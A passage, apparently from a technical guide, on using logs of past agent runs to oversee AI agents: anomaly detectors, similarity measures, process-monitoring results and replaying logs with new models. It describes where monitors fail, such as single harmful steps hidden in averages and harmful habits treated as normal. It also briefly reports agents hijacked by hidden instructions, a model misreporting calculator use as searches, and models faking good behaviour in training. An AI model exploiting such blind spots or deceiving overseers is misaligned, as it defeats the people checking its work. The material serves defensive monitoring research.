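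A 5% false alarm rate is far too high when harm is rare, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Lower rates require a lot of data. If the overseer wants to flag only one normal run in 1,000 but has just 1,000 held-out runs, the threshold depends almost entirely on the strangest one or two of them. The false alarm rate also holds only while new normal runs resemble the old ones.

### An early test on system calls

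In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues used a baseline of normal behaviour to detect break-ins to computers. They recorded *system calls*, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. From normal runs, they listed which calls followed which within a short window, then counted the pairs of calls in a new run that were not on the list.

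The same method works with tool calls. Suppose a normal run at the shop consists of five calls, and the window covers each call and the next two:

| Tool call | Next call | Call after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read code | Search code | Back up database |
| Search code | Back up database | Alter table |
| Back up database | Alter table | Run tests |
| Alter table | Run tests | |

A new run skips the backup and makes four calls: read code, search code, alter table, run tests. It contains five pairs, and three are missing from the baseline table. For example, "alter table" has never come directly after "search code". The run's mismatch rate is therefore 60%. A real baseline would combine many runs, so it would allow several calls in each position.

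Forrest and colleagues built their main baseline for sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but about 1,500 pairs of calls described all of this behaviour. With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two addresses keep sending a message back to each other, was not malicious but had a rate of 1.8%, higher than some of the successful attacks.

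The normal messages had no mismatches only because the researchers had added every pair from them to the baseline. They had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use, so the experiment gives no realistic false alarm rate.

They expected the method to work for many programs because a program's code rarely changes, so its system calls come from fixed places in the code. An agent chooses its steps anew for each task, so its normal behaviour is likely to vary much more. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records the system activity of repeated agent runs and calculates how similar they are, which could help measure this variation. Any such detector will miss behaviour that closely resembles its baseline.

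### Three attempts at a detector for agents

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, reports three attempts to detect faulty agent runs. The baseline came from 5,752 good runs, some written as plain-language commands and others as tool calls. To create anomalies for the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other good runs. The results below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evidence used | F1 |
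| --- | --- |
| Average of the embeddings of all steps | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| Match between the whole run and its task | about 0.82 |
| Match with the task, plus the order of the steps | 0.88 and 0.94 on two datasets |

In the first attempt, the combined test set had 1,000 good runs and 836 altered ones, so a detector that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three detectors that used averages scored below that.

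Averaging fails because a single bad step barely changes the average of many ordinary ones. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a run has 19 ordinary steps at (1, 0) and one dangerous step at (0, 1). The dangerous step has a cosine similarity of 0 with the others, but the average of all 20 steps is (0.95, 0.05), which has a similarity of 0.999 with an ordinary run. Normal runs usually differ from one another by much more than this.

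An overseer could score each step separately, but this creates more chances for a false alarm. If each ordinary step has an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a run of 20 such steps has an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

For the second attempt, Advani trained an embedding model to place each run close to its own task. This helped with steps that didn't belong to the task, but it ignored the order of the steps. The final system adds a network that compresses the ordered steps into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from them. Because the network was trained only on good runs, it should reconstruct a strange sequence less accurately, and the error contributes to the anomaly score. On a separate validation set, reconstruction alone gave an F1 of 0.75, task matching alone 0.82, and the two together 0.92.

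The compression makes detection worse on long runs. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, and many overseers judge runs far longer than 11 steps.

Language models that judged the runs did about as well as Trajectory Guard. On the combined test set, Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for Gemini Flash 1.5 and 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini, both now old models. Its main advantage was speed. It took 32 milliseconds per run, while the fastest judge took 557, so it could be useful as a first filter.

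Advani also tested the detector on runs from two outside collections. It caught 86% of the attacked runs in one and 92% of the failed runs in the other. Neither collection contained normal runs, so these tests could not measure false alarms. The detector may have flagged some runs only because they came from an unfamiliar source.

### Learning the order of work and the rules behind it

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns more explicit patterns from normal runs. It first arranges an agent's tools into levels. A tool that always comes before another goes on a higher level, while tools that agents use in either order share a level. It then uses the levels to split each run into short units of work.

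A language model summarises similar units as rules. For example, two units from a simulated clinic might send patients to orthopaedics, one for knee pain and the other for arm pain. The resulting rule lists both symptoms as reasons for an orthopaedic visit. For a new run, the system first checks the order of the run's tool calls, then uses the language model to check whether the run satisfies the relevant rules.

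The researchers built two test agents, one for the clinic and one for company purchasing. Each produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The others kept a familiar sequence but made a wrong choice, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table compares language models that judged the runs alone with the same models inside TraceAegis:

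| Model | Clinic F1, alone | With TraceAegis | Purchasing F1, alone | With TraceAegis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Every model improved on both tasks, which is encouraging for an overseer who wants to add past runs to a merits review. The largest gains came on runs that depended on local conventions. On its own, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the 150 purchasing runs with a familiar sequence and a wrong choice, but it caught 130 with TraceAegis. It is harder for a model to guess which division of a company buys audit services than to guess that back pain doesn't call for a psychiatrist.

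However, both agents followed nearly fixed workflows, averaging five tool calls in normal clinic runs and nine in normal purchasing runs. They are more like Forrest's programs than like a coding agent that decides what to read and change. Even so, the published rates for DeepSeek-V3 imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs.

The team also tested the system at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The system caught 132 of 140 runs in which the company's testers had deliberately disturbed the agent's workflow. The team gives no false alarm rate for this test.

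### Training on damaged copies of good runs

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model on bad runs as well as good ones. They started with 34,436 good runs from five areas, including coding, web browsing and simulated household tasks. For each run, a language model introduced an error by changing one step, then continued the run from that error. This produced 31,742 damaged runs, which the team paired with the originals. Because the changed step was already known, nobody had to label the errors by hand.

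The damaged runs contain three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers. In some, the agent fails because of bad reasoning or a wrong action. In others, it completes the task but wastes steps. In the rest, it carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. Many of these errors would do no harm, so the detector checks the quality of the work more than its safety.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to decide whether a run was damaged and identify the first bad step. On new runs, its average F1 for the two classes was 0.82, up from 0.70 without the training. It identified the bad step and described the error acceptably 54% of the time, up from 6%. Knowing where to look in a long run could save an engineer considerable time. But none of the untrained models in the comparison had more than eight billion parameters, so the test doesn't show whether a much stronger model would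 need the training.

In another test, the team trained the detector without household tasks and then tested it on them. The F1 was 0.83, almost as high as when household tasks were included in training, which suggests that the detector learned something that applies beyond a single kind of work. However, it located only 38% of the errors, compared with 53% when it had trained on such tasks. The same process had damaged both the training runs and the household runs, so the detector may also have learned to recognise that process.

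### Whether synthetic anomalies resemble real failures

Synthetic anomalies are easy to produce in large numbers, and the researchers know what is wrong with each one. But they may be easier to detect than real failures. In one of Advani's examples, GPT-5 took a search for new songs and inserted a command to close the music app. The shop's column drop is harder to detect because it looks like a natural part of making the checkout page faster. Advani acknowledges that relying on GPT-5's anomalies risks circularity. The same process produced the anomalies used to set Trajectory Guard's alarm threshold.

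People who reviewed 500 of TrajAD's runs agreed with the recorded kind of error 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the errors introduced into the runs match their labels, but not that agents fail in the same ways during ordinary work.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker has hidden in the material they read. They trained the detectors on synthetic runs, some hijacked and some not, then tested them on recorded runs by five other models. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One type of detector reached 0.996 when they both trained and tested it on the recorded runs. In each dataset, a detector could separate hijacked runs from the rest by superficial features, such as repeated wording,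 that didn't carry over to the other dataset.

These detectors learned from labelled attacks, so the result doesn't directly measure a baseline built only from normal runs. The recorded runs also came from a test environment, not real incidents. Still, the result is a strong reason not to trust a high score on synthetic anomalies alone. A merits monitor asked a language model whether each action served a goal the user hadn't set. It had trained on neither dataset but did much better on the recorded runs, with an AUROC of 0.93.

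Detectors can also score well by memorising tasks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a detector on simple facts such as tool names and response lengths. Its AUROC was 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.64 when the test tasks were new. Adding the content of tool calls and responses raised the AUROC on new tasks to 0.89. An overseer who logs only tool names may therefore lack the most important evidence.

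An organisation could test for these problems by keeping its few real failures out of the training data and mixing them with normal runs of the same tasks. It might learn more from even 20 such failures than from thousands of damaged copies.

### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for anomalies in a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. The proposed method is meant to detect that difference.

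This could avoid some false alarms, because the detector should ignore an unfamiliar task that the agent handles in its usual way. It should still flag a task that looks ordinary if the agent handles it in a new way. ARC hoped that the method might also expose a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons but changes its behaviour in use. However, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of the "reason" for a prediction, and the experiments so far use simpler statistical measures.

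In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They built baselines from the models' internal activity on easy questions with correct answers. The detectors then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The new names mattered because detectors could succeed in an earlier version of the test by recognising a single name.

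The best detector that used only normal data had an average AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks. On addition, the detectors averaged 0.86 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama. On judging a text's sentiment, they averaged 0.49 and 0.53, which is close to guessing, even though both models had learned the faulty rule.

When detectors could also use unlabelled data from the test, the best scores rose to 0.94 and 0.79. An overseer could do the same with a batch of recent runs, but only after those runs had taken place. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them for serious risks. Their models answered single questions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours. The overseer would also need access to the model's internal activity, which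 companies using a model through a provider usually lack.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a report by the research group EleutherAI, found that none of the mechanistic methods it tested consistently did better than simple statistics on the model's internal activity. An unusual internal process may also be harmless. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC researcher Mark Xu, says that a core problem is relating these anomalies to bad behaviour.

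### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to all these detectors is that many unusual runs are harmless and some harmful runs are ordinary. A new project, tool or agent version can make hundreds of good runs look strange. Abbasi and colleagues reduced the share of tool calls that used familiar tools. Once it fell below about half, the detectors that had done best with familiar tools did worse than the others. Randomly hiding tool names during training removed most of this problem.

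A bad habit common in the log causes the opposite error. Suppose the shop's agents have always altered tables without a backup. A missing backup would be normal in a baseline built from their runs, so the detector would pass runs without one. If one agent then made a backup, five of the seven pairs in its run would be new, a mismatch rate of 71%, and the detector would flag that run.

Such a habit can also be hard to remove from a baseline. TraceAegis assumes that new runs can add relationships between tools but can't invalidate the ones already learned. If an unsafe sequence enters the baseline, later safe runs won't remove it, so somebody has to find the bad run and rebuild the baseline without it.

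A separate baseline for each kind of task would reduce false alarms. A column drop may be rare among all the shop's runs but common in database work, so a detector with a database baseline would not flag every drop. It might still flag a drop without a backup if most earlier drops had one. But 40 database runs would be too few to set a precise threshold, and a new kind of task would have no baseline. Variety within the baseline also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as the stored cases covered more kinds of ordinary situation, while simply adding more cases brought diminishing gains.

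Labelled failures help detect harmful habits that an anomaly detector would treat as normal. An organisation can remove runs that later proved harmful from its baseline and keep them in a separate store. If a new run has a similarity of 0.90 to its closest normal run but 0.96 to a known failure, the overseer has a reason to examine it even though it looks ordinary. This requires outcome labels, and the main convenience of an anomaly baseline is not needing them. It also works only for kinds of harm that somebody has already recognised.

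The overseer can also use the anomaly score only to choose which runs to examine more closely. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead describes a system that aims to block any action inconsistent with known legitimate runs. That may suit an agent with a narrow job, but it would seriously hinder one that often receives new tasks.

Sinha and colleagues built a two-stage system for robots. A fast detector compares the current scene with recorded normal experience. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model decides whether it is dangerous, while the robot keeps a safe alternative available. In one demonstration, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off a drone's detector, and the language model correctly let the drone continue its landing.

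In a driving simulation, the best text-based detector tested caught 95% of unusual scenes and flagged 5% of normal ones. GPT-4, judging the scenes without stored experience, caught 74% and flagged 19%. The detector worked from accurate lists of the objects in each scene, which a real robot would not always have. In a separate test with a simulated air taxi, GPT-4 reasoned about scenes already known to be unusual and chose to intervene in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

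For an agent's plan, the slower stage could be a stronger model or an engineer reviewing the plan on its merits. False alarms would then do less harm, since an unusual but harmless plan would usually be delayed only a little. This review would miss harmful habits, because runs that look normal would never reach it. To find those habits, the organisation would also have to review a random sample of normal-looking runs and check what happened after they ended.

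## Choosing which past runs count as similar

Base rates, precedents and anomaly scores all depend on how similarity between runs is measured. Most of the systems described so far compare the wording of runs or the order of their steps. An overseer could also match runs by what the agent could damage, where it was working or which agent it was, and these choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same plan.

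### What an overseer can compare

Suppose the online shop's agent now plans to delete the rows of long-inactive customers from the live customers table. The overseer could compare this plan with past runs in at least six ways:

| What to compare | In the deletion plan | What a match can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task text | "Clean up old customer records" | How much the request leaves to guesswork |
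| Proposed plan | Find customers with no orders in five years, then delete them | Whether the agent will keep to the plan |
| Tool calls so far | Read the schema, count the rows | Steps the agent hasn't taken yet |
| Permissions and reversibility | Write access to the live database, no way to restore the rows | Whether the agent has picked the right rows |
| Environment | Live database during business hours | Recent changes that nobody logged |
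| The agent | Model, version, instructions and tools | Chance differences between two runs by the same agent |

The wording of a request and the look of the desktop can also affect how a run ends. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat tasks on a desktop computer. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear what counted as success, the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Two requests for the same job may therefore carry different risks if one is vaguer than the other. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the same share from 61% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but barely changed it for Kimi 2.5.

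### Measures of similarity

Software can check permissions with a yes-or-no test, but it needs a numerical measure for texts and sequences of actions. For texts, this is usually the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which has a simple formula:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. If "delete old rows from the live table" has the embedding (3, 4) and "delete old rows from the test table" has (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, even though deleting from the live table is riskier. An overseer can reduce this problem by searching only among runs with the same permissions and the same kind of database.

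*Edit distance* is the smallest number of steps to insert, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the present plan is to read the schema, make a backup, delete rows and run tests. Past run A followed the same steps but skipped the backup. Past run B made the backup but ended by emailing a colleague instead of running tests. Each run is one edit away from the plan. Dividing that distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives both runs a similarity of 0.75.

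Two other common measures separate them. One counts the pairs of consecutive steps that appear in both runs and divides by the number that appear in either. The other finds the longest series of steps that appears in both runs in the same order, possibly with gaps, then doubles its length and divides by the combined length of the runs.

| Measure | Run A, no backup | Run B, different last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
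| Edit distance, as a similarity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shared pairs of steps | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Longest shared series | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Which past run is closer depends on the measure, and none of the measures reflects that a missing backup matters more than a missing test. An overseer could give some edits more weight than others, for example by counting a missing backup as three edits.

A *graph* represents each distinct action as a point and draws an arrow from each action to the one that followed it. One simple way to compare two graphs is to calculate the share of arrows they have in common, which for these runs gives the same numbers as shared pairs. Graphs are most useful for runs with loops. If one agent alternates between editing and testing for 20 steps and another for three, their graphs are identical, but their edit distance is 17. Whether to count those runs as similar depends on if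 the repetition is a warning sign.

### One plan, two classes

For the deletion plan, a search by wording returns 50 past runs, of which 1 failed (2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 11%). A search for runs with the same permissions and an irreversible step returns only 12, of which 3 failed (25%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 57%).

A closer look is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 2.5%, given the earlier costs of $100 for an engineer's time and $4,000 for a failure. The expected loss is $80 based on the first class, so the overseer would let the plan go ahead, but $1,000 based on the second, so the overseer would call an engineer.

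The first interval extends well above 2.5%, so the 50 runs don't establish that the plan is safe enough to skip the check. The second interval is entirely above 2.5%.

The overseer should also find out why the classes differ. Suppose the shop could have undone 46 of the 50 deletions, and none of those 46 failed. The other four were irreversible and also belong to the class of 12. The two classes then no longer conflict, because the 2% mostly describes deletions the shop could undo. If reversibility made no difference, the chance that all three failures among these 58 runs would fall in the class of 12 would be only 0.7%.

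However, that figure is valid only if the overseer decided beforehand to examine reversibility. Someone who tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the log has about a 13% chance of finding at least one split this striking by luck.

Always choosing the class with the highest failure rate would not work either, because any plan belongs to some tiny class with a bad record, such as three runs on a Friday with one failure. Shrinkage guards against this by pulling each class's estimate toward the overall rate, with the strongest effect on small classes. If the overall rate of 5% is given the weight of 20 runs, the estimate for the 12 runs falls from 25% to 12.5%, which still justifies a closer look. The estimate for the 50 runs rises from 2% to 2.9%, just above the 2.5% threshold, though it would stay below the threshold with a weight of less than 10 runs.

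The overseer can also change the plan so that it belongs to a different class. If the agent marks the rows as deleted and removes them a month later, the deletion can be undone during that month, and the 46 harmless runs become much more relevant.

### Results from business processes

Researchers who study business processes have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. Companies and hospitals log each case, such as a loan application or a patient's treatment, as a series of events. *Predictive process monitoring* uses finished cases to forecast how an unfinished one will end.

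*Predictive Monitoring of Business Processes* (Maggi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2013) describes an early system that uses edit distance to find finished cases that began like the current one. It keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.8, but adds less similar cases if fewer than 30 qualify. It then fits a decision tree, a branching series of questions about facts such as a patient's age and diagnosis, to predict whether the current case will meet a goal.

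They tested the system on the records of 1,143 cancer patients at a Dutch hospital. It learned from the earliest 80% of cases and predicted whether the rest would satisfy five rules about which events should happen and in what order. The table gives the share of correct predictions, along with the share that someone would get right by always predicting the more common result:

| Rule | More common result | Similarity of 0.8 | Similarity of 0.5 | Best-supported half |
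| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.0% | 74.3% | 69.3% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 94.2% |

Similar cases helped with four of the five rules. On the third rule, the system was right 88% of the time, but always guessing negative would have been right 94% of the time because only 6% of the results were positive. Harm in agent runs is usually rarer than that, so an overseer should never accept an accuracy figure without comparing it to the accuracy of a constant guess.

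Loosening the threshold to 0.5 brought in more cases but lowered accuracy on three rules and raised it on two. When the researchers kept only the roughly half of predictions that were based on the most past cases, accuracy rose on every rule. Those predictions may have been easier to make, but the result supports letting a system decline to predict when it has little evidence.

*Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) compared 11 methods on 24 prediction tasks from nine logs. Some methods train one statistical model on all past cases. Others train a separate model for each group of cases, for example grouping them by latest event, by number of events so far, or into clusters of similar cases. *Clustering-Based Predictive Process Monitoring* (2015) had proposed clusters partly to speed up predictions for many running cases at once. The nearest-neighbour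 method trains a new model for every prediction, using only the closest past cases, at most 50 in the usual setting.

These are the AUROCs for some of the tasks, using the type of model that did best on average:

| Outcome to predict | Share of cases | All cases | Clusters | Same latest event | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital reopens a bill | 5% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
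| Hospital never closes a bill | 10% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis patient enters intensive care | 14% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Insurer takes a certain key step | 16% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Building permit breaks a rule | 19% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Training on all cases scored best or tied for best on 10 of the 24 tasks. Grouping cases by number of events did so on 8, by cluster on 6 and by latest event on 5. Clustering usually worked best with only two to seven clusters. Nearest neighbours generally did worse than the other groupings. If an outcome occurs in 5% of cases, 50 neighbours would contain only two or three examples of it on average, which is very little for a model to learn from.

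This result counts against the simplest form of the outside view, but a better search might still work. The search matched cases only on how often each kind of event had occurred, and ignored facts such as a patient's test results. A model trained on all the cases can learn which facts matter. An organisation with a large log should probably train a model on all its runs, and use the most similar ones mainly as examples for reviewers.

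How each case was described affected the results more than how the cases were grouped. Descriptions that summarised every event so far usually worked better than those based on the latest event alone. For an agent, that would mean recording whether it made a backup at any point, as well as the command it proposes now.

### Graphs and strings of coding runs

Researchers can reduce a coding agent's run to a graph or a short string, even though it is less orderly than a loan application. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues use both in LivePlan, a system that monitors and advises a coding agent (*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, 2026).

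LivePlan's graph includes the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, and an arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated itself. Each step in the string is a letter for one of a few phases, such as N for navigating the code, R for reproducing the bug, P for patching and V for validating the patch. A run might become NNNRPPV. If it ends without a V, the agent never tested its patch.

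Fixed rules check both for ten warning signs. If a step shows one of the more serious signs, such as submitting an untested patch or repeating steps without making progress, the system blocks it, up to five times in a row. If the sign is milder, such as staying in one phase for a long time, the system lets the agent continue but gives it advice, which may come from a stronger model.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Pro, alone | With LivePlan | SWE-bench Verified, alone | With LivePlan |
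| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

Every agent solved more tasks with LivePlan. In another version, the stronger model reviewed the run every five steps without the fixed rules. Agents' solve rates on SWE-bench Pro were 2 to 5 percentage points lower with that version than with LivePlan. It also made each agent fail 11 to 17 tasks that the agent had solved alone, compared with 2 to 7 for LivePlan.

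Most of the rules come from the researchers' view of how a repair should proceed, so these gains are not evidence for the outside view. Past outcomes inform only the warning an agent gets after seven consecutive steps in the same phase. The threshold is seven because the longest such stretch had averaged 5.6 steps in runs that solved their task and 7.6 in runs that didn't.

Runs that begin alike can end very differently. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues compared phase strings from runs of the same task with and without LivePlan, which doesn't itself search for similar runs. They measured similarity by the longest shared series of phases and found it was often between 0.8 and 0.9 before the first piece of advice, but lower over the whole run. They attribute the drop to the advice, though two unassisted runs might also diverge over time.

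Phase strings also leave out most of what an overseer needs to know about harm. Correcting a typo and deleting rows from a live database could both count as P. Phase strings would work better alongside permissions and reversibility than in place of them.

### Whose runs count

Even the same agent can get different results on the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. So for roughly two tasks in five, a single past run of exactly the same task could have been either a success or a failure.

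The agent's set-up matters as well as its model. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. They varied the information in the instructions, the time limit, the size of the model and two other settings, and ran each combination five times. The information in the instructions had the largest effect. In 42% of the combinations, some of the five runs finished and others didn't.

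Asking the agents to verify their answers barely changed how they checked their work, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. A log should therefore record each agent's instructions and tools as well as its model name.

When an organisation changes models, it has to decide how far the old model's record still applies. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, measure how alike two models are without running either on new tasks. They use a fixed set of logged runs, called *reference trajectories*. At every step, they give each model the history so far and calculate the probability that it would take the recorded action. They take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the model's average, so that a model doesn't look different merely because it is less confident overall.

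Suppose there are only three steps:

| Model | Logarithms of the probabilities | After subtracting the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1, −2, −3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| B | −2, −3, −4 | 1, 0, −1 |
| C | −3, −2, −1 | −1, 0, 1 |

The distance between two models is the square root of the average squared difference between their adjusted numbers. It is 0 between A and B, which favour the same actions, and √(8/3), or about 1.6, between A and C.

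The researchers placed 100 open-weight models on such a map, using 500 reference runs from ALFWorld, the simulated household. They then predicted each model's success rate from the rates of the models closest to it. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect, and compares it with predictions from a model's size or from the average of its family:

| Tasks | Nearest models on the map | Size | Family |
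| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The map worked very well for the kind of task it came from, but poorly for web tasks. Choosing similar models by their distance on the map worked better than choosing them by family in all four comparisons, so two models from the same developer aren't necessarily a good match. Models close together on the map also took similar sequences of actions in ALFWorld, even when they came from different families.

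The shop could use this method to compare a new agent with its predecessor on logged database work, and rely less on the predecessor's record if the two are far apart. Nobody appears to have tested whether that improves forecasts of harm. The method also requires the probability a model assigns to a given action, which many commercial providers don't supply. The distances are reliable only for identifying which models are closest, so the shop can't convert them directly into weights for past runs.

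### How records go out of date

The relationship between a feature and an outcome can change over time. In one of the hospital tasks, Teinemaa and colleagues tried to predict which sepsis patients would return to the emergency room within 28 days. Every method scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Patients who returned tended to have higher values on a blood test called CRP in the earlier period, but lower values in the later one. A random split of the data would have mixed the two periods and could have hidden the problem.

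Agents change much faster than hospitals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the horizon on its mostly software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, which matches the estimate in an earlier LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Tests can also become outdated. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, while the November report puts the best public models' horizons at up to 27 hours.

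A year-old log comes mostly from agents that could manage only much shorter tasks than current agents can. Its success rates are probably too low for current agents, but its harm rates could be too high or too low. A better agent makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but its users may also give it longer jobs and wider permissions.

One solution is to give older runs less weight. If the weight halves every six months, a run from a year ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. With 40 runs from a year ago and 10 from today, the estimate is about as precise as one from 32 equally weighted runs. An overseer can't use METR's figures to decide how quickly to reduce the weights, because those figures measure ability, not risk. The overseer has to test different rates on the log to find the best one.

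### Replaying old work with a new model

Another way to update the record is to give a new model the situations in the log and see what it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each logged conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave.

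The hardest baseline to beat was a simple base rate, the forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. An old model's record can evidently remain useful for some purposes even while abilities change quickly, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

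The replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, which suggests using the most recent conversations.

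Replaying an agent's run is hard because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock replay", in which a new model receives the recorded tool results from an old investigation. The software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and verdicts. This is safe and uses few resources, but the log has no result for a command that the old model never issued.

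Williams and colleagues filled that gap by having a language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff and gave the simulator each original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6%. This is strong evidence that the simulations are realistic, but it doesn't establish that forecasts of harm from such replays are accurate.

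Replays of ordinary work will also miss most very rare harms, as the log does. For a more targeted test of the deletion plan, the shop could restore copies of the database for the 12 irreversible runs, let its current agent attempt each task several times, and count how often it deletes the wrong rows.

### Testing a similarity rule

An overseer can test a similarity rule on the log before relying on it:

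1. *Hold out the most recent runs.* Sort the log by date and set aside the last fifth, as both process-monitoring studies did. For each held-out run, the search may use only what the overseer would have known when the agent proposed its plan.
2. *Choose the rule on the older runs.* The candidates might include wording alone, permissions and reversibility alone, and a mixture, with different numbers of neighbours and different weights for age. Use a later part of these older runs to compare them.
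3. *Compare the winner with the overall rate.* Apply it once to the held-out runs, and check whether the neighbours' outcomes give better forecasts than the overall failure rate in the older runs.
4. *Fix the rule in writing.* Record the features, weights, minimum number of runs and threshold for action before looking at the next plan. A reviewer can still stop a plan because of a newly discovered fact, but shouldn't be able to search for a more convenient class.
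5. *Report when no close match exists.* Set a minimum similarity, below which neighbours no longer predicted better than the overall rate on the older runs.

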